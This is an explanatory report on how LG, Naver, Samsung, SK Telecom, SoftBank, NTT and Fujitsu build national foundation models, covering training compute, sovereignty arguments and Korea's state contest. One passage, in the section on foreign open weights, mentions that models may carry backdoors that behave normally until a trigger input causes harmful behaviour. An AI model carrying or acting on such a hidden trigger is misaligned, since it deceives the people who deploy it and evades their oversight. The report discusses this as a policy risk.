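# Korean and Japanese technology conglomerates building national foundation models

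## The companies, their models and the terms needed to follow them

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on a broad range of text and often images and sound, that its developer or others adapt to many uses. The chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on foundation models built by American companies. The strongest models that anyone may download come mostly from China. Companies and ministries in South Korea and Japan rely on both, and in recent years the two governments have funded domestic alternatives. A national model is a foundation model that a domestic organisation builds and its government backs or adopts as an alternative to foreign ones.

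Seven large companies do much of this work: LG, Naver, Samsung and SK Telecom in Korea, and SoftBank, NTT and Fujitsu in Japan. They sell phone contracts, memory chips, refrigerators, advertising and IT services. None of them began as an AI laboratory or relies on its models for most of its income.

### The seven companies

Newspapers tend to call all seven companies conglomerates, though the word fits some better than others. In Korea it usually means a chaebol, a group of legally separate companies, often in unrelated industries, controlled by one founding family. Samsung, SK and LG are among the largest. The mobile operator SK Telecom and the memory-chip maker SK hynix both belong to the SK group. LG AI Research, a laboratory that LG's companies fund jointly, builds the group's models.

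Japan had family groups like Korea's until the Allied occupation broke them up after 1945. A Japanese conglomerate today is either a loose circle of companies that own small stakes in one another, or a single big company with many subsidiaries, such as SoftBank, NTT or Fujitsu. NTT was the state telephone monopoly until 1985, and the government still owns about a third of it. SoftBank is closest to the Korean pattern, because its founder, Masayoshi Son, still runs the parent company, SoftBank Group, which invests in technology firms around the world. The group includes the mobile operator SoftBank Corp., whose subsidiary SB Intuitions builds the Sarashina models.

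Naver, which runs Korea's largest online portal, is an internet company rather than a family-controlled manufacturing group. Its founder holds only a small stake. Korea's competition authority lists it among the country's large business groups because of its size.

| Company | Country | Main sources of income | Model family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LG | Korea | Home appliances, displays, batteries, chemicals | EXAONE |
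| Naver | Korea | Advertising, online shopping, payments, webtoons, cloud services | HyperCLOVA X |
| Samsung | Korea | Memory chips, phones, televisions | Gauss |
| SK Telecom | Korea | Mobile and broadband subscriptions | A.X |
| SoftBank | Japan | Mobile subscriptions, technology investments | Sarashina; also a founder of Noetra |
| NTT | Japan | Telephone and data networks, IT services | tsuzumi |
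| Fujitsu | Japan | IT services, servers | Takane |

SoftBank, NEC, Sony and Honda set up the company Noetra in 2026 to build Japan's state-funded multimodal model, meaning one that handles images, video and sound as well as text.

The seven companies differ enormously in what they can afford. Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026) put Samsung's operating profit for July to September 2026 at 107.4 trillion won (about $80 billion), 106.5 trillion of it from chips. Naver's operating profit in the same quarter was 451.3 billion won, less than half a percent of Samsung's. It had fallen by a fifth in a year, and Korea JoongAng Daily's *Naver operating profit down over 20% in Q3* reports that the company blamed its AI spending. Most of Naver's sales still come from its home market, with advertising, shopping and related services making up 1.95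 trillion of the 3.47 trillion won, according to 정's *네이버, 3분기 매출 3조4724억원⋯AI·콘텐츠 투자에 영업익 4513억원* (2026).

The cost of building AI therefore shows in Naver's accounts. Samsung profits from other companies' AI because data centres buy its memory chips, and its own model has a limited role. Samsung (2024) introduced the second generation, Gauss2, as a tool for its own staff that included a coding assistant, an office chatbot and a program that summarises calls for its call centres. It planned to use the model in Samsung products later.

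### Tokens, parameters and the two stages of training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short chunks, often a word or a piece of a word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens. A tokenizer designed for English tends to cut Korean or Japanese into many small pieces, and each additional token takes computing time. K-EXAONE is LG's entry in Korea's state contest for a national model. According to LG AI Research's *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026), LG enlarged the model's vocabulary from 100,000 to 150,000 distinct tokens and used about a fifth of them for common sequences of words. On average, each token covered about 30 percent more text than in LG's previous model.

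Parameters, or weights, are the numbers that make up a model, and training sets their values. The first stage is pre-training, in which the model predicts the next token over trillions of tokens of text and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch to reduce the errors. The model gains nearly all of its general knowledge at this stage.

Pre-training produces a model that can continue a text but is not much use as an assistant. Post-training turns it into one, and LG did this for K-EXAONE in three steps. It first trained the model on examples of instructions with suitable responses. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and the training strengthens whatever earned a good score. LG applied this to problems in mathematics, code and science where a checking program or another model can judge the answer. Finally, LG had the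 model write several responses to the same request, scored them for qualities such as safety and style, and trained it to produce responses like the better ones.

A company can also skip pre-training and do only the later training, starting from weights that another developer has published. This is far cheaper and can produce a good product, but that product may not count as domestic.

### Total and active parameters

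Developers often announce a model by its parameter count. SK Telecom's A.X K1 has 519 billion parameters, and the company called it the largest Korean model at the time, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026). LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 passed it in July 2026 with 750 billion. In Japan, SoftBank and its partners want a model with roughly a trillion parameters by the end of the decade, according to The Decoder's *Steel giants, automakers, and banks plan to build Japan's answer*.

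These are total parameter counts, and for most large models the total is a poor guide to how much computation the model does, because they use a design called mixture of experts. In an ordinary, "dense" model, every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture of experts, many layers contain a set of parallel blocks, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. K-EXAONE has 128 experts in such a layer. The router picks eight, and a further expert handles every token, so each token uses nine. Only about 23 billion of the model's 236 billion parameters are active for any one token.

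Total parameters determine how much memory the model needs, because every expert must be loaded in case the router selects it. Active parameters determine how much arithmetic the model does per token. LG's earlier EXAONE 4.0 was a dense model with 32 billion parameters. K-EXAONE has more than seven times as many in total but uses fewer per token.

Neither count measures quality. In the autumn of 2026 LG released K-EXAONE 2.5, which it made by training K-EXAONE 2.0 for another eight weeks. The score on AutomationBench, a test of automating office work with online software, rose from 16.9 to 74.6, according to 이 (2026), in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*. LG ran the tests itself, so the exact size of the gain is somewhat uncertain, but the improvement came from more training, not a larger model.

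### Open weights

A model has open weights if its developer publishes the parameters so that others can download and run it. The term covers only the parameters, and developers of such models typically withhold key details such as the training data, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *LG AI Research discloses details of K-Exaone* (2026). Herald Business' *LG AI Research unveils K-EXAONE 2.0 with 750 billion parameters* reported that LG released K-EXAONE 2.0 on Hugging Face, the site where most developers share models, under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use it commercially.

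Users with permission to run a model may not have the hardware to do so. At one byte per parameter, 750 billion parameters take up 750 gigabytes. An Nvidia B200, a graphics processor (GPU) made for AI data centres, holds 192 gigabytes, so the weights alone need at least four such chips, and processing text takes additional memory. 이 reports that an LG team leader acknowledged people had found the large models hard to try for this reason. In November LG responded by offering K-EXAONE 2.5 free of charge through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the provider's machines. This is convenient, but it loses part of the benefit of open weights because users' data leaves their premises.

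### Training compute and how to estimate it

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Researchers and regulators like this measure because it depends neither on the price of chips nor on the developer's choice of benchmarks. A rule of thumb gives a good estimate for pre-training:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

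The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per active parameter per token. To make a prediction, the model multiplies each active parameter by an input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations. The training program then works backwards through the model to find out how each parameter contributed to the error, which takes about twice as much computation, or another four operations. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, and it fits models that train on long runs of text better than it fits image models.

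LG publishes both inputs for K-EXAONE: about 23 billion active parameters and 11 trillion tokens of pre-training data. So

6 × (23 × 10^9) × (11 × 10^12) ≈ 1.52 × 10^24 FLOP,

and 1.52 × 10^24 is the figure that LG itself reports. Somebody who put in the total of 236 billion parameters would get 1.56 × 10^25, about ten times too much, which is the commonest mistake with models of this design.

The match is so close that LG very probably used the same formula instead of counting operations on its machines. The match therefore shows that the published numbers are consistent, but it is not independent evidence that they are right. LG's figure also covers only pre-training, so it leaves out post-training, any experiments and abandoned runs, and the computation other models used to generate the synthetic text that LG mixed into its data.

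K-EXAONE's pre-training would take about 96 years on a single chip that kept up 5 × 10^14 operations a second, a plausible rate for a good data-centre GPU. A thousand such chips would take five weeks. This is why a government that wants a national model usually begins by finding GPUs. The token count is also an important part of a technical report, because outsiders cannot tell from a model's size alone how much training it had.

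### Eight dates, 2021 to 2026

- May to December 2021: Naver presents HyperCLOVA, a language model with 204 billion parameters, and LG follows in December with the first EXAONE.
- November 2023: Samsung shows the first Gauss model, and NTT announces tsuzumi.
- August 2025: Korea's contest begins. Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, the startup Upstage and the game company NCSoft's subsidiary NC AI lead the five teams, and the government sets aside around 200 billion won ($136 million) for chips, data and researchers, according to The Korea Times' *Consortia unveil models for national AI project*.
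- 15 January 2026: the science ministry drops Naver Cloud and NC AI after the first evaluation, though it had planned to drop only one team, as KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển* reported.
- July 2026: Noetra starts full-scale research with money from 44 companies and organisations, Fujitsu among the participants. Its chief executive came from SoftBank, and Stan (2026), in *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*, describes a $6 billion bet with state backing.
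- 18 August 2026: the ministry drops Motif Technologies, a startup that had joined after the first cut. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, names the three teams still in. The ministry is to choose the last two in February 2027.
- 9 November 2026: LG opens K-EXAONE 2.5 to outside developers. The Korea Times' *LG AI Research opens K-EXAONE 2.5 API free of charge* (2026) adds that LG wants a model of "frontier-level performance", its phrase for the world's best, by January 2027.
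- 15 December 2026: launch date for "AI for all", a set of public chatbots and assistants on Korean models from teams under SK Telecom, its rival KT and the messaging company Kakao, as announced in The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

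## What makes a model sovereign, and the case for paying for one

Korean and Japanese officials call the models they fund sovereign, as do the companies that build them, but they do not all mean the same thing. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of the academic literature, found that several projects with different aims share the phrase "AI sovereignty", which can hide their differences.

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) defines a sovereign AI strategy loosely, as one that lets a country influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. A country could do that with foreign models if it controlled how people used them. Korea's science ministry is much stricter, and dropped Naver from the contest for a national model because Naver's entry contained parts that the Chinese company Alibaba had trained.

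### Five questions to ask of a model

*Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) divides AI sovereignty into four pillars: data, compute, models, and norms (laws and safety standards). These pillars suit a whole country better than a single model, for which five narrower questions are easier to answer.

- Who controls the developer? The developer is domestic if the people who appoint its managers and the courts that can give it orders are in the country. LG AI Research qualifies, and the Seoul office of an American lab does not.
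- Who trained the weights? They are domestic if a domestic developer trained them from random starting values.
- Whose data and language did the model learn from? This is a matter of degree, since even a Korean developer trains on a great deal of English.
- Whose chips and data centres does it run on? The site, the owner of the machines and the maker of the chips can belong to three different countries.
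- Who can cut off access? What matters is whether anyone abroad can stop the model from working, and how fast.

A model can do well on some of these and badly on others. *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the Tony Blair Institute, therefore treats sovereignty as a continuum and measures it by how freely a state can make its own choices about AI.

*AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes legal sovereignty, which covers ownership, jurisdiction and compliance, from operational sovereignty, which is actual control over the running system. Who controls the developer is mostly a legal question, but in an emergency what matters is the operational question of whether someone can cut off access to the model.

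### Localised models and domestic hosting

Localisation means training a foreign model further on Korean or Japanese text. HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, did the equivalent when it built its Arabic models on Meta's Llama 2. The resulting model may handle local language and customs well, but nearly all its other knowledge comes from the foreign developer's pre-training. Localisation therefore helps with the data question but doesn't change the answers to the other four.

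Domestic hosting means running a foreign model in a data centre inside the country. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) cites a distinction from Stanford University's AI institute between data sovereignty, which concerns jurisdiction over personal and government data, and cloud sovereignty, which concerns where a service runs and who controls access to it. Domestic hosting can satisfy a privacy law, but it does not stop the foreign developer or its government from withdrawing the model.

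On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The ban applied inside and outside the country and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Hosting the models on a server in Seoul would have made no difference, because the ban depended on the user's nationality. Anthropic could only comply by switching both models off for everyone.

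Song and colleagues warn about "sovereignty as a service", their name for the localised clouds and compliance packages that technology firms sell to governments. They think these products give governments an appearance of control while making them more dependent.

### Nvidia chips at home, Chinese weights at home

Noetra's planned model is a good test of how much foreign hardware matters to sovereignty. The Japanese company will build it in Japan with state money, but on Nvidia machines. IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (2026) describes the arrangement as "a sovereignty built on dependence". Nvidia supplies the computing and its architecture, while Japan tries to keep ownership of its companies' field data and the models they build from it.

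The risk of relying on American chips depends largely on how quickly a cutoff would take effect. If Washington stopped chip sales to Japan tomorrow, a finished model would keep running on the machines already in place, but Japan would be unable to build the next, larger one. A customer who uses a model through an American company's API can lose access the same day.

A definition that required domestic chips would also exclude every model. Taiwan makes nearly all advanced AI chips, as Song and colleagues point out, so even American models would fail. Chinese models would fail too. The World Economic Forum's *The myth of AI sovereignty* (2026) notes that China remains several generations behind in the machines that print advanced chips, despite enormous spending, and concludes that self-sufficiency is a dead end for smaller countries.

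When a Korean company runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own server, the developer and the weights are foreign, but nobody in Beijing can switch the model off. It is as safe from being cut off as LG's K-EXAONE, and much safer than Claude. The Korean ministry still rejects such weights for a national model, partly because of the licensing risk. The Korea Herald's *Korea’s sovereign AI push stumbles over ‘from scratch’ rule* reports that some observers doubt the ministry would have scrutinized an American component as closely.

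| Case | Developer | Weights | Data and language | Machines | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude through Anthropic's API | American | American | Mostly foreign | Mostly foreign-owned | Anthropic or the US government, the same day |
| Closed foreign model tuned to Korean, hosted in Seoul | Foreign | Foreign, then adjusted | Mostly foreign, some Korean | Korean site, Nvidia chips | The foreign developer or its government |
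| Chinese open-weight model on a Korean server | Chinese | Chinese | Mostly foreign | Korean-owned, Nvidia chips | Nobody, for the copy in hand; the developer can withhold later versions |
| Noetra's planned model | Japanese | Japanese | Includes Japanese companies' field data | Japanese site, Nvidia chips | Nobody, for the finished model; the US can withhold chips for the next one |

### Companies that own part of a US lab

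Several builders of national models have also invested in the American companies whose dominance those models are supposed to offset. SoftBank Group, the parent of the mobile operator behind Sarashina, has by far the largest stake. It has put $64.6 billion into OpenAI and owns about 13 percent of it, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). The holding was worth $99.6 billion on paper at the end of September, before SoftBank put in the last $10 billion. SoftBank's investment in OpenAI is about ten times the one trillion yen (roughly $6.4 billion) that the Japanese state has committed to the programme behind Noetra.

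SK Telecom's stake is smaller but has grown greatly in value. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) reports that the company has invested about $200 million in Anthropic since 2023. Its 38.6 million shares were worth around $3.75 billion at the close of Anthropic's first day of trading on 19 November. That is slightly more than the Korean government plans to invest in its new programme for a frontier model. 정 calculates in *SKT 앤스로픽 지분가치 3.6조~4조, '6조' 기대엔 못 미쳐* that the stake is only about 0.3 percent of Anthropic. Most existing shareholders may not sell for up to 180 days after the listing.

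Samsung Electronics and SK hynix have each reportedly invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, which buys the kind of chips they make. LG CNS, the LG group's IT services company, invested in 2023 through the group's venture capital arm. Naver has committed a reported 10 billion won, about $7.5 million, to an outside fund.

None of this makes Sarashina or A.X less domestic, because that depends on who controls the developer, not on what the developer owns. A stake in an American developer also doesn't bring control over its model. SK Telecom was already a shareholder in Anthropic in June and had just gained access to Mythos through Project Glasswing, a programme for vetted organisations, but it lost that access along with everyone else.

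A large stake could affect incentives, though. Son told an audience in Tokyo in November that he had passed up a chance to invest in Anthropic because SoftBank was already putting money into OpenAI. SoftBank has also taken a $10 billion loan whose terms refer to the value of OpenAI's shares, and a steep fall could force it to post collateral or repay early. SoftBank therefore has more to gain from OpenAI's success than from Sarashina's, but no effect on its decisions about Sarashina has been documented so far. A stake could also help fund a company's own AI work. SK Telecom is weighing a sale of its stake and says it would consider its plans for AI data centres when deciding how to use the proceeds.

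### The argument for state funding

The case for spending public money on a national model depends on four premises:

1. Foreign companies or governments can withhold the strongest models.
2. Open-weight models from abroad do not make up for the loss.
3. A domestic model can be good enough that people would use it.
4. The money would not do more good elsewhere.

If one of the premises behind paying for a sovereign model is false, the government has a better option, such as buying access to a model, downloading somebody else's, or paying for something other than a model.

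### Withheld access

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Korea's internet security agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics got access in early June. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) reported that the American order of 12 June ended their access within days. Korea therefore faced two kinds of restriction in one spring, first a company's own decision about safety and then a government's export control.

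Korean officials now cite both. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said in July that governments would increasingly try to control the strongest models, which he called "almost like nuclear weapons", according to The Korea Times' *Gov't to launch security-focused AI model for public sector this year* (2026). Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of the president's AI council, warned in a speech that the controls could return at any time and that Korea had to remain able to make its own frontier models, according to Nam's *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks* (2026). Sung Kim, chief executive of the startup Upstage, told reporters much the same, according to Business Standard's *Restrictions on Anthropic underscore need for sovereign AI*. All three have some connection to the industry that gets the money. Bae used to run LG AI Research, Ha ran Naver Cloud's AI centre, and Kim's company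 is in the contest.

The obvious objection is that the ban was short and had little to do with Korea. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's American customers also lost access to both models, and its other models stayed available throughout.

Lim Jong-in, a professor of cybersecurity at Korea University, drew a different lesson from Ha's. Advanced AI needs semiconductors, and Korea makes many of them, so Lim wants the government to use that strength to become a partner Washington trusts with access. *Governing AI in the Shadow of Giants* (Draudt-Véjares and Lee, 2026) similarly describes Korean policy as aligning with the United States to gain leverage. Korea and Japan have both joined Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing AI supply chains. Brookings calls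 it the default for countries that have not built their own framework.

Anton Leicht (2026) has long been sceptical of national models, but in *The Moonshot* he finds it most worrying that the ban was accidental. American officials cut off their allies without seriously considering the effect on them, and he doubts that bargaining can bind a government that is not thinking about the other side.

*Against Comparative Advantage*, an essay by a former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce, adds that a country can threaten to withhold chips only if it can endure US retaliation, possibly in another area such as trade. Korea and Japan both rely on American military protection, so retaliation would be hard for them to endure.

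When Washington restored access to Mythos 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick first allowed it only for "certain trusted partners", Fortune (2026) reported. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), so the policy was not only a dispute with one company.

The premise is true, but the June ban proves less than officials conclude from it. During those 18 days, Korean companies could still use Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors, so a national model weaker than these would not have helped anyone. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* separates the risks that an exporter will raise its prices, ration its supply, or cut a customer off completely. Competition between suppliers deals with price rises, and having several suppliers and some domestic data centres helps with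 rationing. Only a complete cutoff calls for a national model, and no exporter has yet imposed one on Korea or Japan.

### Open weights from abroad

A government that fears a complete cut-off could download a Chinese or American open-weight model today and keep it. *Against Comparative Advantage* gives three reasons not to rely on this. First, the supply may stop, as it did when Alibaba kept its two latest Qwen models closed. Second, Chinese models may contain backdoors, which leave a model behaving normally until a particular input triggers harmful behaviour, and researchers still have no reliable way to rule these out. Third, open models are weaker than the best closed ones, and the essay predicts they will stay that way because companies will not give away their best products. Bae has made a similar point about supply, saying that the United States has moved towards closed models and that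 China could follow.

These reasons are weaker than they look. Nobody can recall weights that are already public, so if every Chinese lab stopped publishing tomorrow, Korean engineers could still use the last open versions and keep training them. The fear of backdoors applies mostly to Chinese models and much less to American ones such as Google's Gemma. The complaint that open models lag behind applies to national models as well. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that Korea's next programme aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models, which suggests that the government considers those models ahead.

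The better argument for a country training its own model instead of downloading one is that it keeps people who know how to make the next one. IDC notes that only a few people in Japan can build a foundation model from scratch, and that Noetra has put some of them in charge. Yoo Choon-sik, a former Reuters correspondent, argues in *Sovereign AI and the limits of autonomy* that companies building applications remain subject to foreign licence terms and priorities unless someone in their own country controls the underlying model. Yoo also says that a national model that scores well but has no users would bring little benefit.

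For defence and intelligence, the backdoor problem is serious enough to justify paying for a sovereign model. Lim came to roughly the same view. In June he doubted that the contest could produce a replacement for the world's leading models. In November he told a round table that Korea should keep domestic models for sensitive uses such as national security and cybersecurity, according to *Korea needs AI-ready ontology, should not end with developing models* (Nam, 2026).

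### Good enough for what?

Bae argues that most users do not need the best models, in response to people who say that Korean models will never match them. In a September post reported by The Korea Times' *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (2026), he wrote that industry needs AI that suits each field in cost, speed, security and specialisation. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University agrees that smaller models have their own uses and that Korea should be able to supply models for many fields.

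Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University told The Korea Times that if a Korean frontier model appears, companies and public bodies will probably choose it over the winners of the sovereign model contest (*Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). The same reasoning applies to foreign models, and the conglomerates' own purchases support it. LG CNS adopted Claude for its business in June 2026 and has since spread it to other LG companies. Samsung SDS, the Samsung group's IT company, is rolling Claude out to about 70,000 employees at 20 affiliates. Both groups will pay for a foreign model when they can get one, even though LG has its own model, EXAONE, and Samsung has Gauss. Those models may still be useful, since large companies often use several at once.

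Mythos makes this premise harder to defend. Korea JoongAng Daily reported that Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge of the contest, says the gap with the leading models has widened since April. Bae conceded in July that Korea's models were not yet good enough to meet the new cyber threats, according to The Korea Times' *Korea to launch sovereign AI for cybersecurity this year* (2026). In the short term, the ministry plans to train an existing Korean model further on security data and deploy it in the public sector by the end of 2026. Bae estimated that a model of Mythos's class would need about 10,000 of Nvidia's newest Rubin chips, while domestic developers were getting support equal to 500 to 735 GPUs. So the event officials cite most often as proof that Korea needs its own model involved a task Korean models cannot yet do.

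*Against Comparative Advantage* proposes judging a national model as a fallback. A country would keep buying American AI as its first choice and hold a domestic model ready in case that becomes impossible. Even a weak model is then valuable, because the alternative is no model or an old downloaded one. But the essay recommends the fallback particularly for fields such as national security, where small differences in capability matter and a weaker model is therefore a poor fallback. The idea suits ordinary services better. A tax office or a hospital's records department could work for some months with a model a year behind the best, and would be in much more trouble with none.

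Noetra's backers in Japan make a different case, based on AI for robots. Its chief executive, Hironobu Tamba, calls the company a last chance for Japan to matter in this coming wave of AI, Stan reports. Its 44 investors include manufacturers with factory and machine data that American chatbot developers lack. If that data is good, Noetra does not need to match the best chatbots. IDC questions whether competing companies will hand over their most valuable data.

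### Other uses for the money

Most independent researchers who oppose national models think the money would be better spent on something else. Song and colleagues expect most countries to gain far more from spreading AI through the economy and public services than from trying to train the world's best systems. TechRadar describes an analyst's report that presents Korea's own voucher scheme, which helps businesses adopt AI, as a better example to follow than building national language models. Leicht recommends that governments negotiate long-term import agreements with American developers.

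Leicht also describes how a national model can do harm. A developer that never reaches the frontier fails slowly, and each year its government finds it easier to wait than to admit the loss. Meanwhile, officials are tempted to protect the developer by making public bodies use its products. As an example, Leicht says French civil servants start meetings by struggling with a French-made video-call system, then give up and use the phone.

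*Against Comparative Advantage* responds with the example of Korean steel, arguing that a country can create an advantage it does not start with, and that advisers who look only at present strengths will miss it. In 1969 the World Bank concluded that Korea should not make steel because it had no iron ore, little demand and a far more efficient competitor in neighboring Japan. The US Export-Import Bank then refused a loan to the new steelmaker POSCO. By 1981 the World Bank was calling POSCO the world's most efficient steel producer.

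One success chosen after the fact is thin evidence, and the essay is presented as an exercise in making the strongest case. The larger difficulty is that the frontier keeps moving. According to Leicht, even the most ambitious projects outside the United States and China aim only to reach the computing capacity that America had the year before. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht estimates that a coalition of countries would need around $500 billion over four years to compete at the frontier, and thinks Korea and Japan are unlikely to join one. Korea's planned investment of 4.7 trillion won ($3.48 billion) is 0.7 percent of that, or about 1.4 percent if private companies match it as the plan requires. Leicht admits the estimate is rough, but it would have to be dozens of times too high for Korea's planned spending to be enough.

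The government plans to take shares in the developers this time instead of giving grants, so taxpayers would recover something if the project went well. OpenAI, which has an interest in pleasing its Korean partners and customers, advises Korea in its economic blueprint to both build its own models and work with frontier labs.

The two sides are closer than they sound. Leicht accepts that a weaker domestic developer would be a useful fallback if access to foreign models were really cut off, and would allow it limited support as long as this did not come at the expense of imports. *Against Comparative Advantage* does not call for national models to compete at the frontier either. They differ over how much to spend, and over whether a government that starts such a project can keep it modest.

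Korea's experience so far partly supports Leicht's fear. The contest's original aim was to reach 95 percent of the leading models' performance. When the gap widened, the ministry kept the contest and added a much larger programme. Ryu's defence is that a year earlier Korea had been severely short of GPUs and few of its companies were trying to build their own models.

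## Korea's state contest for a national model

Korea's science ministry runs the Independent AI Foundation Model Project, which Koreans shorten to Dokpamo, as a knockout contest. It supports several teams for about six months, tests their models, drops a team and gives the others more GPUs. It plans to finish with two teams. This suits a government that cannot tell in advance which developer is best, but the early rounds spread scarce GPUs over teams that will later be eliminated.

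### What the teams promised and what they received

On 4 August 2025 the ministry picked five consortia, each led by one company, from 15 applicants. According to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project*, SK Telecom's partners included the game developer Krafton and the chip designer Rebellions. LG AI Research brought in FuriosaAI, which also designs chips, and Naver Cloud's team included an American startup, Twelve Labs. Kakao, KT and Motif Technologies applied and lost.

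Asia Business Daily reported that the ministry judged applicants on their technical record, goals, strategy and the benefit they expected to bring to others. The winners had promised to train their models from scratch and license them for commercial use by other companies. They also planned to expand from text to models that handle images or sound. The licensing promise is a large part of what the public gets in return, because the state supports the companies without taking shares in them.

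Most of the support comes in kind. LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI each got either 512 Nvidia B200 GPUs or 1,024 of the older H100s to use for the rest of 2025. The other two contestants, SK Telecom and Naver Cloud, got none that year because the government was renting the GPUs from them.

All five teams asked for data. The ministry set aside 10 billion won for shared datasets, including some from the National Archives and the patent office, and 20 billion won for broadcast video. Each team got another 2.8 billion won to build its own datasets, bringing the data total to 44 billion won, or about $33 million. Only Upstage asked for help with staff, and the state agreed to cover the salaries and research costs of teams the company recruited abroad.

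GPU support has grown as the number of teams has fallen, to 768 B200s in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 per team in the second half. A ministry official put the rent for 1,000 GPUs at around 40 billion won ($30 million) per team for six months, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침" [일문일답]*. For three teams that is 120 billion won, or 60 percent of what the government originally announced for all five teams.

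### The 95 percent target

The contest's target is 95 percent of the performance of the newest leading models, so a team that doesn't improve its own model falls further short as those models advance. Vice minister Ryu Je-myung says he described the project from the beginning as a game with a moving target, according to 이 (2026), in *[일문일답] 독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*.

Whether a model reaches 95 percent of the best score also depends on the test. A mediocre model can do so on an easy test, where every good model gets nearly full marks. Money Today's *National Representative AI Second Selection* (2026) applied the target to a harder measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent company's composite of tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding and similar skills. Claude Opus led the index in mid-August with 63 points, which would put the target at 59.9. The article gave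 the target as 57, which would be correct for a top score of 60. The best Korean entry scored 47, below both figures.

The ministry has since described a more modest aim for the third round, with Bae, the science minister, telling the National Assembly in October that it was meant to bring the models closer to the open-weight models used around the world, The Korea Times reported. The ministry still cites 95 percent as the contest's target, but Bae's aim is easier to meet because the best open models are weaker than the best closed ones.

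### The first cut, January 2026

LG AI Research won the first evaluation with 90.2 points out of 100, against an average of 79.7. The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* reports that LG earned 33.6 of the 40 points for benchmarks, 31.6 of the 35 from a panel of ten outside experts, and all 25 from users. The experts read each team's technical report and training logs. The users, 49 people who work with AI, including startup founders, tried websites built on the models.

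Teams had to meet an originality requirement to stay in the contest, whatever their score. Naver Cloud failed it because its model included parts that Alibaba had trained. NC AI was also eliminated. That left one team fewer than planned, so the ministry reopened a place to the original applicants and any other qualified company. Naver said it would not try again. Motif Technologies, which had lost in the original selection, won the place in February. By the August evaluation, it had been in the contest for about half a year and its rivals for a year.

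### The August 2026 scoring

For the second evaluation, the ministry again allotted 40 points to benchmarks, 35 to expert assessment and 25 to user assessment, but changed what went into each. The Artificial Analysis index now supplied 25 of the benchmark points. The other 15 came from a benchmark run by the National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state body, which covers mathematics, knowledge, long texts, safety, reliability, Korean and instruction-following.

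Members of the public now gave 10 of the 25 user points. About 1,400 people volunteered, the ministry drew 200 at random with quotas for age and sex, and 185 took part. The ministry published the best score and the average for each item two days after the cut, and 서 (2026), in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*, reported them:

| Item | Maximum | Average of the four teams | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
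| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 9.48 | Motif, 11.9 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.05 | SK Telecom, 13.4 |
| Expert panel | 35 | 28.75 | LG, 29.5 |
| 49 AI startup heads | 15 | 10.53 | SK Telecom, 11.6 |
| 185 members of the public | 10 | 7.03 | LG, 7.6 |

The four teams averaged 22.5 points on benchmarks, 28.8 from the experts and 17.6 from users. The gaps between the first and last team were 4.0, 2.4 and 5.0 points, respectively. User scores separated the teams the most, although users had the fewest points to give. The experts' 35 points had little effect on the outcome because the panel gave all four teams nearly the same mark.

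Motif 3 scored 47 points on the index, well ahead of Upstage's Solar Open2 with 37, SK Telecom's A.X K2 with 35 and LG's K-EXAONE 2.0 with 31 (Asia Business Daily, 2026). Motif ranked tenth in the world and highest outside the United States and China (Lee, 2026).

The ministry apparently divided each index score by four to convert it into contest points, which cut Motif's 16-point lead over LG to 4. Motif's 47 would then give 11.75, close to the 11.9 it received. On that scale, even Claude Opus, with 63, would have earned fewer than 16 of the 25 points. The NIA benchmark hardly separated the teams. The top score was 13.4 and the average was 13.05, so none of the four can have scored below 12.

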